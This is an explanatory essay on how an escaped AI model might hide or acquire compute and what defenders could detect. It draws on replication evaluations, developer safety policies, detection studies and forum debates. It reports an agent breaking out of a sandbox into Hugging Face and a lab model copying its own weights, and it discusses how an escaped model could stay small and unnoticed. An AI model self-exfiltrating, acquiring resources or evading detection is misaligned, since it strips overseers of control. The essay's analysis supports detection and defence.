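# Stealth and compute acquisition by an escaped AI model, and what defenders can detect

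## What choice would an escaped AI model face between hiding and growing?

An escaped AI model is one running on computers its developer does not control, with no person directing it. Nobody has publicly documented such a case. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the worry, in the early days of computing, that machines might slip out of human control. By 2023 researchers were testing language models for the abilities a model would need to keep itself running unaided. The subject drew much wider attention in mid-2026, after AI agents (models that act by running code and using other software) got out of their test environments and into real organisations' systems. Whether anyone would notice an escaped model depends a good deal on how much computing power it used.

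A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*. Training sets those numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can then run the model. *Inference* means running the model to produce output. *Compute* is the processing power used for training and inference, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *Exfiltration* means copying the weights out of the developer's systems without permission. A human thief could do this, and in principle so could the model, which some writers call "self-exfiltration". The weights alone can't take actions such as sending an email, so an agent also needs *scaffolding*, an ordinary program around the model that passes it instructions, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results.

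An escaped model can act only while a machine is running inference on its weights, and somebody owns that machine, powers it and probably bills for its use. A single copy on one rented server has a tiny *footprint*, meaning all the computers, accounts, payments and network traffic that the operation uses. It deals with one seller, through one account, with one series of payments, but it can do only one copy's worth of work. A thousand copies could pursue a thousand tasks at once, and with many more chips the operation might even train a better successor. However, many sellers would then hold records of it, and it would need a source of money for all those payments. If it hijacked machines instead of renting them, many owners would be wondering why a computer had slowed down or a bill had jumped.

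An escaped model that keeps its operation small leaves few traces but can do little. Growing lets it do more, but also involves more machines, sellers and payments, which leave more traces. How quickly the traces increase with size is an empirical question. Calling this a "choice" doesn't have to mean that the model deliberates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines capabilities such as deception purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and leaves open whether AI systems have experiences. Hiding and growing can be defined in the same way, by whether the operation takes on more machines over time.

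### Break-ins, break-outs and escapes

Headlines in 2026 used "rogue AI" for several different things. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four of them. *Breaking in* means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system. *Breaking out* means getting past the limits of the environment that a developer set up for an agent, usually a sealed-off test machine called a sandbox. In a *full escape*, the model ends up running somewhere beyond the developer's reach. In *insider infiltration*, the model stays where it is and uses the access it has for its work to act against the organisation. Sourbut says that break-ins and break-outs have already happened, and he calls full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

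One incident can be two of these at once. In mid-2026 an agent built on OpenAI models, working on a cybersecurity benchmark, broke out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI called this "unprecedented". The computer scientist Alan Woodward, quoted in Scientific American, denied that the agent had run amok and said it had pursued its assigned goal much further than the researchers intended. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, the agent did not escape, because an agent that leaves a sandbox is typically still calling a model on the developer's own servers, and the developer can cut it off.

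The claim that the weights stayed put is an inference. The LessWrong post *but have the weights left the server* demanded that OpenAI demonstrate that no copy of the model was running elsewhere, and that developers do the same after every later break-out. Several commenters thought an escape unlikely. They argued that the model, the scaffolding and the agent's code almost certainly run on separate servers, and that developers heavily protect the server that holds the weights, including by limiting outgoing data. The post's author objected that OpenAI had failed for days to notice the break-out itself. One commenter answered that movement through a company's own infrastructure would produce many more signals than leaving a sandbox does. The argument from separate, protected servers seems sound for this incident, but it only makes an escape unlikely, and a request for evidence seems reasonable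 given how long OpenAI took to notice the break-out.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, grades loss-of-control events by severity in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. At Level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures are ineffective, and there are few options for containment. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents from that summer, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2. No developer or outside investigator had publicly reported a full escape by early December 2026, but this is reassuring only to the extent that monitoring could have detected one. Verma (2026) argued that month, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

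Insider infiltration can become something close to escape. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes a model that runs outside on stolen weights from one that runs unmonitored inside the developer's own data centre. The inside model uses compute the developer has already bought, so it has no sellers to deal with, and the developer may be the only party able to see it. Most of what is publicly known about stolen computing applies to the outside case.

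### When an escape counts as loss of control

An escape would not automatically be a "loss of control" as policy documents now use the term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely expensive or impossible. If a model copied itself to one rented server, and the seller found it and switched it off that afternoon, the episode would not qualify. Nobody would have controlled the model for a few hours, but regaining control would have cost almost nothing. Growth could make an escape qualify by making it expensive to undo. Successful hiding could also make it qualify, because defenders can't shut down a model they haven't found.

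The Report names three factors that loss of control would require: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Deployment depends partly on ordinary decisions about permissions, since a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to replicate that a customer-service chatbot lacks. In February 2026, the Report concluded that models showed early signs of the necessary capabilities, but not at the level loss of control would require. They failed on long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers require of customers. In at least one laboratory study, though, researchers presented a model with files described as its own weights, and the model copied them to a new server. The Report came out before the summer's break-outs, and its account of what agents cannot do is now more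 out of date than its definition.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts that definition for planning responses to catastrophes, but notes that the field has not agreed on one and that other frameworks use the term more broadly. He distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental loss of control, in which, for instance, many interacting systems become impossible for anyone to oversee. An escaped model that resisted recovery would be an adversarial case. The lack of an agreed definition matters in practice because California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to assess loss-of-control threats.

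### Two pictures from 2023

In July 2023 the research group METR, then under the name ARC Evals, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a danger to test for. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, spelled out what it would take. A system has the capability to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

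- earn an income, whether from honest freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into more compute;
- set itself up on fresh machines, weights and scaffolding included, and get better over time;
- notice when a plan isn't working and switch to a different one.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left exfiltration off the list. They wanted a measure that would still be useful if somebody leaked or stole the weights, since the model's inability to break out would then protect no one.

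They worried mainly about growth. Once a system can replicate outside human control, they argued, anyone trying to put a limit on the harm has to consider what it might do with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". The copies could spend their resources on multiplying further, running faster or training more advanced successors. Even crude schemes such as blackmail could do serious harm at that scale.

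In 2023, the team built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one phishing run of more than a hundred actions, the agent researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. The team concluded that its agents were far from capable of replication, but warned that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) pointed out that the tasks tested the component abilities separately instead of the whole process from end to end, and that only three of the twelve related to self-replication.

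Jan Leike, who then co-led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a rather different picture in a blog post on self-exfiltration that September. His rule of thumb was that developers control a model if it runs on their servers. Once it runs elsewhere, they can contact whoever administers the machines but may not get an answer. Leike thought exfiltration was probably impossible to reverse, because copies are easy to make and hard to track down. But he doubted that an escaped model could keep up with the laboratories, which would take a very large number of chips and world-class research skill. He thought it more likely that the model would fall behind newer ones and find an economic niche where it could earn enough to pay its cloud bills, perhaps through crime. He expected a lot of chaos and harm from that, though not necessarily catastrophe.

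Kinniment and colleagues imagined a population that multiplies, while Leike imagined something closer to a small criminal business. His point about research skill has weakened since 2023, as models have taken on more of the work of AI research. His point about chips holds up better, because a model cannot create a data centre by writing code, and a larger operation has to get its hardware from someone who might keep records.

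### Replication in developers' safety policies

Most leading developers now evaluate new models for capabilities relevant to loss of control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But Anthropic's safety policy, now in its ninth published version, gives replication less prominence as a named danger than it once did.

The first version of Anthropic's RSP, in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic also adapted METR's idea. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which quotes its wording, the company wanted to know whether a model could make "meaningful progress towards accumulating resources", exploit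 security flaws, deceive people and survive with no human stepping in to stop it.

Later versions of the policy gave more and more space to research ability. Anthropic (2026) writes in its running history of the policy that the 2024 autonomy evaluations were aimed at tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research and development in two, with one level for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating the scaling of models. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research and development. None of these thresholds depends on whether a model can obtain servers and copy itself onto them.

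Parts of the concern are still covered under other headings. For models that reach the research threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophe autonomously. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". These searches are a defence against infiltration and might also catch an exfiltration in progress.

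There is a decent case for the change, because a model that can automate AI research is dangerous whether or not it escapes, and good protection of the weights works against both human thieves and self-copying. But a threshold on research ability does not directly measure how a model would fare after escaping, which was the focus of METR's four abilities. It also gives a cloud provider nothing specific to look for.

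### Evidence about a case nobody has seen

No escape has been confirmed, so all the evidence comes from cases that only partly resemble one. Tests and incidents involving AI agents are the closest in one respect, because a real model is acting. But in the break-outs of 2026, the developer was supplying the compute and, so far as anyone has disclosed, still held the weights. Such episodes show what agents do when they get an opportunity, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model could keep itself running for a year while people tried to stop it.

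Evidence from crime fills some of that gap. Thieves have long taken over other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency (*cryptojacking*), and more recently other people's AI accounts and servers (*LLMjacking*). These are real thefts of compute, and the victims sometimes noticed. However, the thieves are people, who can abandon a lost machine and start again later, and mining puts a different load on hardware than a large model does. *Botnets*, networks of hijacked devices under common control, offer a long record of how size relates to survival, but many consist of home routers and cameras, which could not run a large model.

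Spies who stay inside a network for months are a better match for the patient, quiet end of the tradeoff. But they usually want information, and stealing documents takes very little processing power, whereas an escaped model would need compute for as long as it was active. Research on *anomaly detection*, software that learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, addresses the defender's side. Researchers usually test this software on data in which they have already labelled the attacks, but working security teams have no such labels. Proposals to monitor the sale and use of compute are even further removed from practice, since many of them describe records that nobody keeps yet.

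The historical record is also biased, because it includes only the thefts, botnets and intrusions that somebody found. Operations that stayed too small to attract attention are missing from the statistics, as an escaped model that hid successfully would be. Average times to discovery therefore leave out the intruders most relevant to this question, and the bias is hard to correct because nobody knows how many there are.

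## How much computing does an escaped model need, and what traces does it leave?

A model runs at a useful speed only when its weights are in fast memory close to the processor. The machine has to read a large share of the weights for every word or part of a word the model produces, and reading them from disk each time is usually far too slow. Most of this work happens on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that have their own memory, with at least 80 GB each in most recent data-centre models. An escaped model therefore needs, at a minimum, roughly as many chips as it takes to hold its weights.

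### The memory arithmetic

A *parameter* is one of the learned numbers that make up the weights. To estimate the minimum, multiply the number of parameters by the bytes that each one takes up, divide by the memory on one chip, and round up:

chips needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ memory per chip

A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each has 1,000 GB of weights. This size is illustrative, since the leading companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their closed models. The weights alone need at least thirteen 80 GB chips, and in practice the model needs somewhat more, because the chips must also hold working memory for the text it is handling. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each has only 54 GB of weights, which fit on one chip with room left for working memory.

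Real systems roughly follow this arithmetic. In the laboratory self-replication experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model ran on one 80 GB chip and a 122-billion-parameter model ran on two. Two such chips hold 160 GB, so the larger model can't have used much more than 1.3 bytes per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, it would have needed four chips.

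The minimum number of chips also falls as chips gain memory, even if the model stays the same. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) lists newer NVIDIA chips with 141 GB of memory (the H200) and at least 192 GB (the Blackwell data-centre line). The illustrative model would fit on eight H200s or six Blackwell chips.

Bytes per parameter can also change, because engineers often compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely. This saves memory but can make the model less capable. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model that its makers had compressed to 7.2 GB, about a quarter of a byte per parameter. It fitted on a modest gaming card and ran faster than a less compressed version, but it got 12 of 47 items right, while the less compressed version got 19. This was one small test, and all the lost points came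 from a single field.

The company Edge0 (2026) makes a more extreme claim, that its 145-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop with a peak memory use of 29 GB. That is 0.2 bytes per parameter, so either the model is very severely compressed or much of it stays on disk until needed. If the claim is true, the simple arithmetic gives a good estimate for ordinary setups but not a strict minimum. Enough memory doesn't guarantee good performance either. *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* (Tom's Hardware) reported that memory capacity alone could not overcome severe software bottlenecks on a high-end gaming card.

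### What a practitioner estimated

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how well people outside the AI companies could detect an AI system operating beyond human control, using public information and the methods that security analysts already use to track hackers. Over twelve weeks they reviewed the literature on investigation, cyber threats, AI safety and governance, and interviewed 14 unnamed practitioners whose work ranged from AI security to human-rights investigations. They call the interviews the empirical core of the study, but their chapter on hardware and traces draws on only four of the interviews, so some of its findings are one person's opinion.

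One of the four, a cybersecurity director, said that a frontier-capable system needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs in a standard configuration. This agrees well with the calculated requirement of eight H200s or thirteen 80 GB chips for a trillion parameters. The director said that *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each word, need seventy-two or more.

The higher figure is harder to explain. Seventy-two 80 GB chips hold 5,760 GB, almost six times what the illustrative model needs. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't require that many chips either, since the model that Air and colleagues ran on two chips has that design. The director may have been thinking of the large installations that AI companies use to answer many customers quickly. If so, seventy-two is reasonable for a commercial service but much too high as a minimum for running one copy.

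Barnett (2026) also gives a small number in *The Closing Window*, writing that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on "a single cluster of only a few GPUs". He puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 TB. Some open models from mid-2026 have more than two trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding their weights would take more than twenty-five 80 GB chips, which is still a tiny fraction of the number needed for training.

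*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* cites prices of roughly $25,000 to $40,000 for a chip of the 80 GB generation, so thirteen would cost $325,000 to $520,000, a purchase that would stand out in most households and many small firms. But the same paper estimates that manufacturers shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with 80 GB or more. Thirteen is less than a millionth of that total, so a shortage of suitable hardware would not stop a single copy of the model from running, and nobody could detect that copy from the total.

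### Would a model on small hardware matter?

Several people interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues doubted that models on consumer hardware posed much of a near-term threat. A software engineer who builds AI products said that local models on machines costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart" and that their reasoning is extremely limited. The engineer also said that the price of computer memory had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected rising hardware prices to push advanced AI further towards the big cloud providers. The interviewees mostly pictured an agent that acts on a local machine but relies on a model in the cloud for its reasoning. An AI company could then cut the agent off, as in the break-outs of 2026.

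Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided they had to, and reaches a much more worrying conclusion. He argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could "very likely" run on an unmonitored cluster, because frontier models are small compared with the hardware that trained them. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe or substantially help to develop a model that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. "Unmonitored" refers to a proposed international regime that would move every cluster above a certain size into a monitored data centre. Nobody has set up that regime, so almost any cluster would currently count as unmonitored.

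I think these two positions conflict less than they appear to.

The engineer was talking about a $5,000 computer, whereas Barnett has in mind a small group of data-centre chips costing perhaps $300,000 to $500,000. Both could be right about today's hardware. How soon a capable model will fit on a cheap machine is still in dispute.

Benchmark scores suggest that it won't take long. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. The best American one was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. However, the top open-weight models are generally too large for a home computer, so these figures apply more to Barnett's cluster than to the engineer's $5,000 machine.

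Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. In a passage that the Longterm Wiki reproduces, Epoch AI says that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. If that lag still held in December 2026, such a card could run models that matched the frontier of between December 2025 and June 2026. Bollinger and colleagues note that by early 2026, frontier agents could complete well-defined software tasks that take experts more than four hours. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year, partly because hardware and algorithms are getting more efficient.

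However, Epoch AI itself warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than the scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers open models of all sizes, found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

People who use small models for real work report something similar. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter model that runs quickly on two older gaming cards and beats a well-known rival on most published coding benchmarks. It ranked below that rival in the first independent test of real coding work because it read the code but edited no files. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, runs models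 of 27 and 35 billion parameters in his software business. He says the card paid for itself within two or three months, but he still can't trust the models unsupervised because they fall into infinite loops and make things up, especially when he compresses them enough to fit a consumer card.

So the engineer's verdict looks too harsh on raw ability but fairly sound on reliability. Reliability matters more for an escaped model than for Ellis, who can restart a model that gets stuck. But some harmful work needs little reasoning. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulated how much processing power and memory speed a single chip would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, using two chips outside export controls for comparison. The simulations assume that a human attacker plans the campaign, and planning is what small models do worst.

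Which model escapes also matters. Anybody with a gaming card can already download a 27-billion-parameter model, so an escaped copy would add fairly little to what criminals have today. Losing a developer's strongest closed model would be more serious, but if it is anywhere near the illustrative size, it needs a cluster to run. That barrier is temporary, because if hardware requirements keep falling, a model with the abilities of today's frontier models will eventually run on a single card.

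### What traces would it leave?

Bollinger and colleagues started from a profile of the system they wanted to detect, adapting the Diamond Model, which security analysts use to describe an attacker by identity, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. The framework suited the problem because analysts can fill in much of it from observation, even when they know nothing about the attacker's aims.

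Their escaped-agent threat model, which they call the "power-seeking agent", is an AI agent that leaves its developer's control and accumulates resources in ways that lead to significant harm. It might copy itself out, or somebody might steal it. In their hypothetical scenario, the agent first obtains extra compute inside the laboratory. By the time researchers notice the odd usage and try to isolate it, several copies are already running elsewhere. (A second threat model covers agents that an institution has deployed on purpose and that drift beyond their intended role.)

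That definition requires growth, so it excludes a model that escaped and then stayed on one small cluster, although such a model would be harder to find. Bollinger and colleagues also assume that an escaped agent needs infrastructure that somebody can observe, and they acknowledge that this could be wrong. They write that the opportunities for detection shrink dramatically if agents can run on minimal hardware.

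The traces depend heavily on where the model runs and where its actions take place. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four configurations:

| Configuration | Where the model runs | Who holds the main records | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted enterprise agent | Usually an AI company's servers | The AI company and the organisation using the agent | Almost nothing, unless records leak |
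| Agent inside a software product | Servers that the vendor uses | The vendor; its clients get a filtered view | The vendor's general security record |
| Hybrid agent | An AI company's servers, while actions happen on a local machine | The machine's owner and the AI company | In principle, connections to the AI company |
| Fully local agent | The operator's own hardware | The machine's owner | Close to nothing |

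These categories describe agents that people have deployed, and an escaped model doesn't fit them well. In the enterprise and hybrid cases, the weights normally stay with an AI company, so the model hasn't escaped in the sense used here. The fully local case is closer, but it assumes that the operator owns the hardware. An escaped model would be running on somebody else's machines, so a seller or a victim would hold some records, and "close to nothing" is a little too pessimistic. However, traffic to AI providers, the most reliable trace according to the study, would not reveal a model running on its own weights.

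The study also sorts traces into three tiers by how much access an investigator needs:

- *Open* traces are available to anyone. They include activity in public code repositories and reports in public databases of AI incidents.
- *Semi-open* traces are observable in principle, but only by somebody with access to a platform or a network.
- *Closed* traces, such as a machine's internal logs, require inside access, legal process or physical presence at the machine.

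The most detailed traces are closed ones, which the fewest people can see. Bollinger and colleagues rate the replication of an AI system across infrastructure as highly valuable to detect. Based on interviews and literature, they provisionally judge the feasibility of detecting it to be low from open sources and high with regulatory access.

Traces that an escaped model could leave may be missing when someone looks for them. The technical papers behind the study describe the records that AI systems can produce, but not how many survive or how long companies keep them. Some AI companies let enterprise customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs entirely. One interviewee suggested tracking data-centre construction through satellite images and announcements of chip purchases. This might help detect an enormous operation, but it would probably miss one that used thirteen chips, which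 would fit into a couple of servers.

### Who holds the records?

Suppose the illustrative model were running on thirteen rented chips. The cloud provider would know which account had rented the chips, how heavily they were being used and whether the bill had been paid, but not necessarily what they were computing. A bank or payment company would see money going to a cloud provider, which is an ordinary business expense. A network operator would see connections to and from a data centre.

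The AI company that developed the model might have the most revealing record, showing a transfer of about 1,000 GB out of its systems. It would have few records of what the model did afterward, because it logs the requests that customers send to its servers, and a model running on its own weights elsewhere doesn't send any.

Each of these records looks unremarkable on its own. The cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that spikes in GPU use and unauthorised hardware would be the most visible signs of a self-hosted agent. The researchers nevertheless conclude that an escaped agent's computing is hard to tell apart from legitimate automated activity. Ordinary use of AI makes this harder, because a cloud provider should expect to see groups of chips busy running models. The study cites industry projections that inference would account for about two-thirds of all AI computing by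 2026, up from a third in 2023.

The spending may not stand out either. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce five million tokens (words or parts of words) of output a day, which would cost about $75 at an AI company's prices, or roughly $27,000 a year. Many companies pay more than that for a single employee. Renting thirteen chips around the clock would be a different expense, but the estimate gives some idea of how little one agent could spend.

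An investigator could learn much more by combining these records. A large transfer out of an AI company, followed by a new cloud account renting enough chips to hold a model of that size, would be worth investigating. According to Bollinger and colleagues, no institution currently combines network, financial and technical records to look for AI systems outside human control. The companies that hold the records have no general duty to share them for this purpose, and the data formats and agreements needed for sharing don't exist at scale. One interviewee thought that voluntary sharing was "deeply unlikely" and that only regulation would change that.

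Security teams that investigate break-ins don't usually record whether an AI system was involved, because it doesn't affect the immediate job of stopping the intruder. If a model is running on somebody's own hardware, the only outside evidence might be a report from a person who dealt with it and noticed something strange. Public incident databases accept such reports, but no government or company has committed to investigating them.

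## Why might growth expose an escaped model, and why might it not?

One copy of a model on thirteen rented chips would leave a few routine records with a few companies. Several people have argued that a hundred copies would be much easier to find. Others think that size matters less than whether anyone is looking. Many of the arguments on both sides appeared in a 2024 forum debate about autonomous replication and adaptation, the set of abilities that METR proposed testing for in 2023.

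Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French non-profit CeSIA, started the debate by arguing that people who work on AI safety were neglecting the danger of escaped models. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, answered that the danger was overrated. To stay relevant, Ngo said, an escaped model would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models with far less compute. If it grew large enough to spend serious money, it would also have to fool the police and anyone else who monitors large sums. He therefore expected it to stay small and fall behind, or to grow and be noticed. His argument concerned models of roughly human ability or slightly above. He thought superintelligent systems could keep up without being detected.

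### The case that growth exposes

The claim that a growing operation becomes easier to find rests on three premises:

1. A larger operation deals with more outsiders, such as sellers, payment companies and (if it steals) victims.
2. Each outsider has some chance of noticing that something is wrong.
3. Somebody who notices will act, and the discovery of one part will lead to the others.

The first two premises give a simple formula. Let p be the chance that the owner of any one machine notices something in a given month, and let n be the number of machines. If the owners notice independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them does is

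1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%. The chance of discovery in a month is then 1% with one machine, about 10% with ten, and 63% with a hundred.

Nobody knows the real value of p. If sellers check almost nothing, it might be 0.001% instead of 1%, and the chance that anyone notices one of the hundred machines falls to about 0.1% a month. The formula also gives only the chance that somebody notices at least one machine. When p is 1%, one owner in a hundred notices each month on average, and the other ninety-nine machines keep running unless the first discovery leads investigators to them. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

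Growth also multiplies mistakes. A thousand copies will make about a thousand times as many errors as one copy, and some will be visible to outsiders, who could report them. Ngo thought that an operation spending millions of dollars on compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities have many ways to detect and suppress. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that investigators could look for billing anomalies and patterns in compute purchases.

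Growth might not expose an escaped model, because buying a lot of compute is normal. Plenty of companies run AI models, and the successful ones rent more chips every month. In the 2024 debate, Ngo conceded that it would be hard to stop an escaped model from committing crimes to raise money, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagreed, saying that legitimate compute didn't seem easy to lock down because somebody would have to stop people from buying or renting ordinary eight-chip servers. Another participant said they had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check. Those twenty-four chips would be more than enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

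Governments could require sellers to check who is buying. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms use strong identity checks or require proof that the customer is human. Segerie doubted that such checks could ever eliminate escaped models completely. One participant who shared his worries still thought the checks would slow a model's first steps a lot.

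If sellers did run these checks, a larger operation would again be more exposed. An operation that buys from ten sellers has to pass ten checks instead of one, and the same formula applies with p as the chance of failing a check. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* found that models could not reliably pass the checks that cloud providers use. But the reply describes only what governments and sellers *could* do. Where nobody checks, growth through ordinary purchases might expose an escaped model very little. Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of METR's 2023 paper, pointed out that even if the United States and its allies strictly controlled chips, some other countries might adopt laxer controls, perhaps to attract AI talent.

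### The case that a small model matters little

Ngo also argues that an escaped model that stays small falls behind. Laboratories keep training better models, so each year the escaped model becomes less competitive at whatever it does for money. Defenders use the newer models too, so breaking into systems gets harder.

An escaped model might struggle even to pay its GPU rent. Segerie used a round figure of $1 an hour per GPU. He argued that a model earning more than that per GPU could rent more GPUs and grow exponentially, although he expected the growth to level off at some point. At his price, a trillion-parameter model would have to earn about $114,000 a year just to rent the thirteen GPUs needed to run one copy, in a market where every customer can already hire an AI.

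A participant in the 2024 debate doubted that any profit would be left for an escaped model, because companies would set up their own money-making agents under human management and compete until the price of AI work fell to roughly the cost of the compute. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post about open-source agents that cover their own costs, gives about a 35% chance that something like this happens within a few years. A commenter there raised the same economic objection in more detail. The commenter argued that corporate copies of a model get cheaper compute, storage and electricity and have existing customers, so any firm can add another AI worker for less than a lone agent spends to keep running. The commenter thought crime wouldn't solve the agent's problem, since cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would have similar advantages over it.

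This argument seems convincing for a model that pays for its compute, but much less so for one that steals it, which has no bill to cover and can survive on very low earnings. Its exposure would then depend on how soon the victims of the theft notice.

The lag of open-weight models behind the frontier suggests roughly how quickly an escaped model would become obsolete. That lag is between three and ten months, depending on the measure. If a frontier model escaped, it might be that long before anybody could download an equally good one, and after that the escaped model would have little to offer criminals that they couldn't get for free. One forum commenter wrote in 2026 that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, could have made somebody a millionaire in 2011, but that a business built on it today would lose to anyone running a current model.

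#### Could an obsolete model still do harm?

A model that falls behind newer models keeps the abilities it had when it escaped. Whether it can break into a hospital depends on the hospital's security, and only indirectly on how good the newest model is. A 2026 continuation of the debate was largely about this point. One side compared self-spreading agents to a virus, which only needs to be good at infecting and spreading. The other side answered that the newest models would find and fix the weaknesses that older ones could exploit.

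The optimists have some support. Hugging Face detected and contained the agent that broke into its systems largely with its own AI defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and someone who works in cybersecurity estimated in the same 2026 discussion that at least two out of three companies could not withstand a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. This person named hospitals as among the worst, but admitted that the sample was biased, since customers tend to call when they are already under attack. Even so, a good defence does not help an organisation that hasn't installed it, and old weaknesses can stay open for years.

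Segerie raised a different possibility, that a small presence might persist until conditions changed in its favour. If governments paused AI development because nobody had worked out how to make advanced models safe, the laboratories would stop, but an escaped model might go on improving. It could also benefit from open-source developers, who keep finding ways to run models on less hardware. Ngo replied that a world capable of pausing AI development would also be capable of throttling escaped models.

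Greenblatt thought Ngo was probably right about that, but he put the chance at only maybe 60%, which was too low to reassure him. AI projects run by humans need employees, who are fairly easy to track, but an escaped model would not need any. He guessed that having quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. A 2026 forum post revisiting the debate expressed much less concern about escaped models in general, but made an exception for roughly this case. According to the post, if governments stopped companies from deploying their best models, defenders would lose the advantage that was supposed to keep the older, escaped ones in check.

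People might also steal the escaped model. Jan Leike suggested this in his 2023 blog post because a model running itself might not have good security. He added that paying customers could misuse it too. The risk is greatest in the first months, while no equally capable model is available to download. During that time, even a model that earned almost nothing could be quite dangerous if stolen, because a criminal group or a government might have far more hardware to run it on.

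An escaped model that stays small may well go unnoticed, though people might still object to it if they found it. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post about a related kind of agent, treats noticing such an agent as the first challenge for anyone who wants to shut it down. Unless it is visibly hurting people or flagrantly breaking the law, it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. These agents consist of about 50 KB of text files and rely on a commercial or open model for their reasoning. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is twenty million times larger, so the comparison overstates an escaped model's chances of going unnoticed. But these agents can be easier to stop, because an AI company can cut off any that depend on its servers.

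### Could anyone shut all of them down?

The 2024 participants disagreed most about the long-term outcome. Segerie thought that an agent which could fully adapt, including by hiding and resisting shutdown, would become something like an endemic virus. It would need to survive in only one place to spread again, and eradicating it completely would be impractical. He gave a 60% probability that this would start an irreversible, gradual loss of control. He was less worried about the earliest versions, which he expected to be "very dumb" and possibly easy to stop if they caused enough disruption.

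Wijk argued more narrowly that roughly human-level escaped agents, in a world like that of 2024, might be difficult to shut down *fully*, even with a concerted global effort. Many untracked GPUs were already scattered around the world, and many sellers asked buyers for very little identification. He also pointed to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived heavy and expensive efforts to eliminate them.

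He thought the world could shut escaped agents out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would worsen as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips with more care. He did not expect the agents to control even 5% of all GPUs, and he did not think the skills needed to survive would be enough to make a takeover possible.

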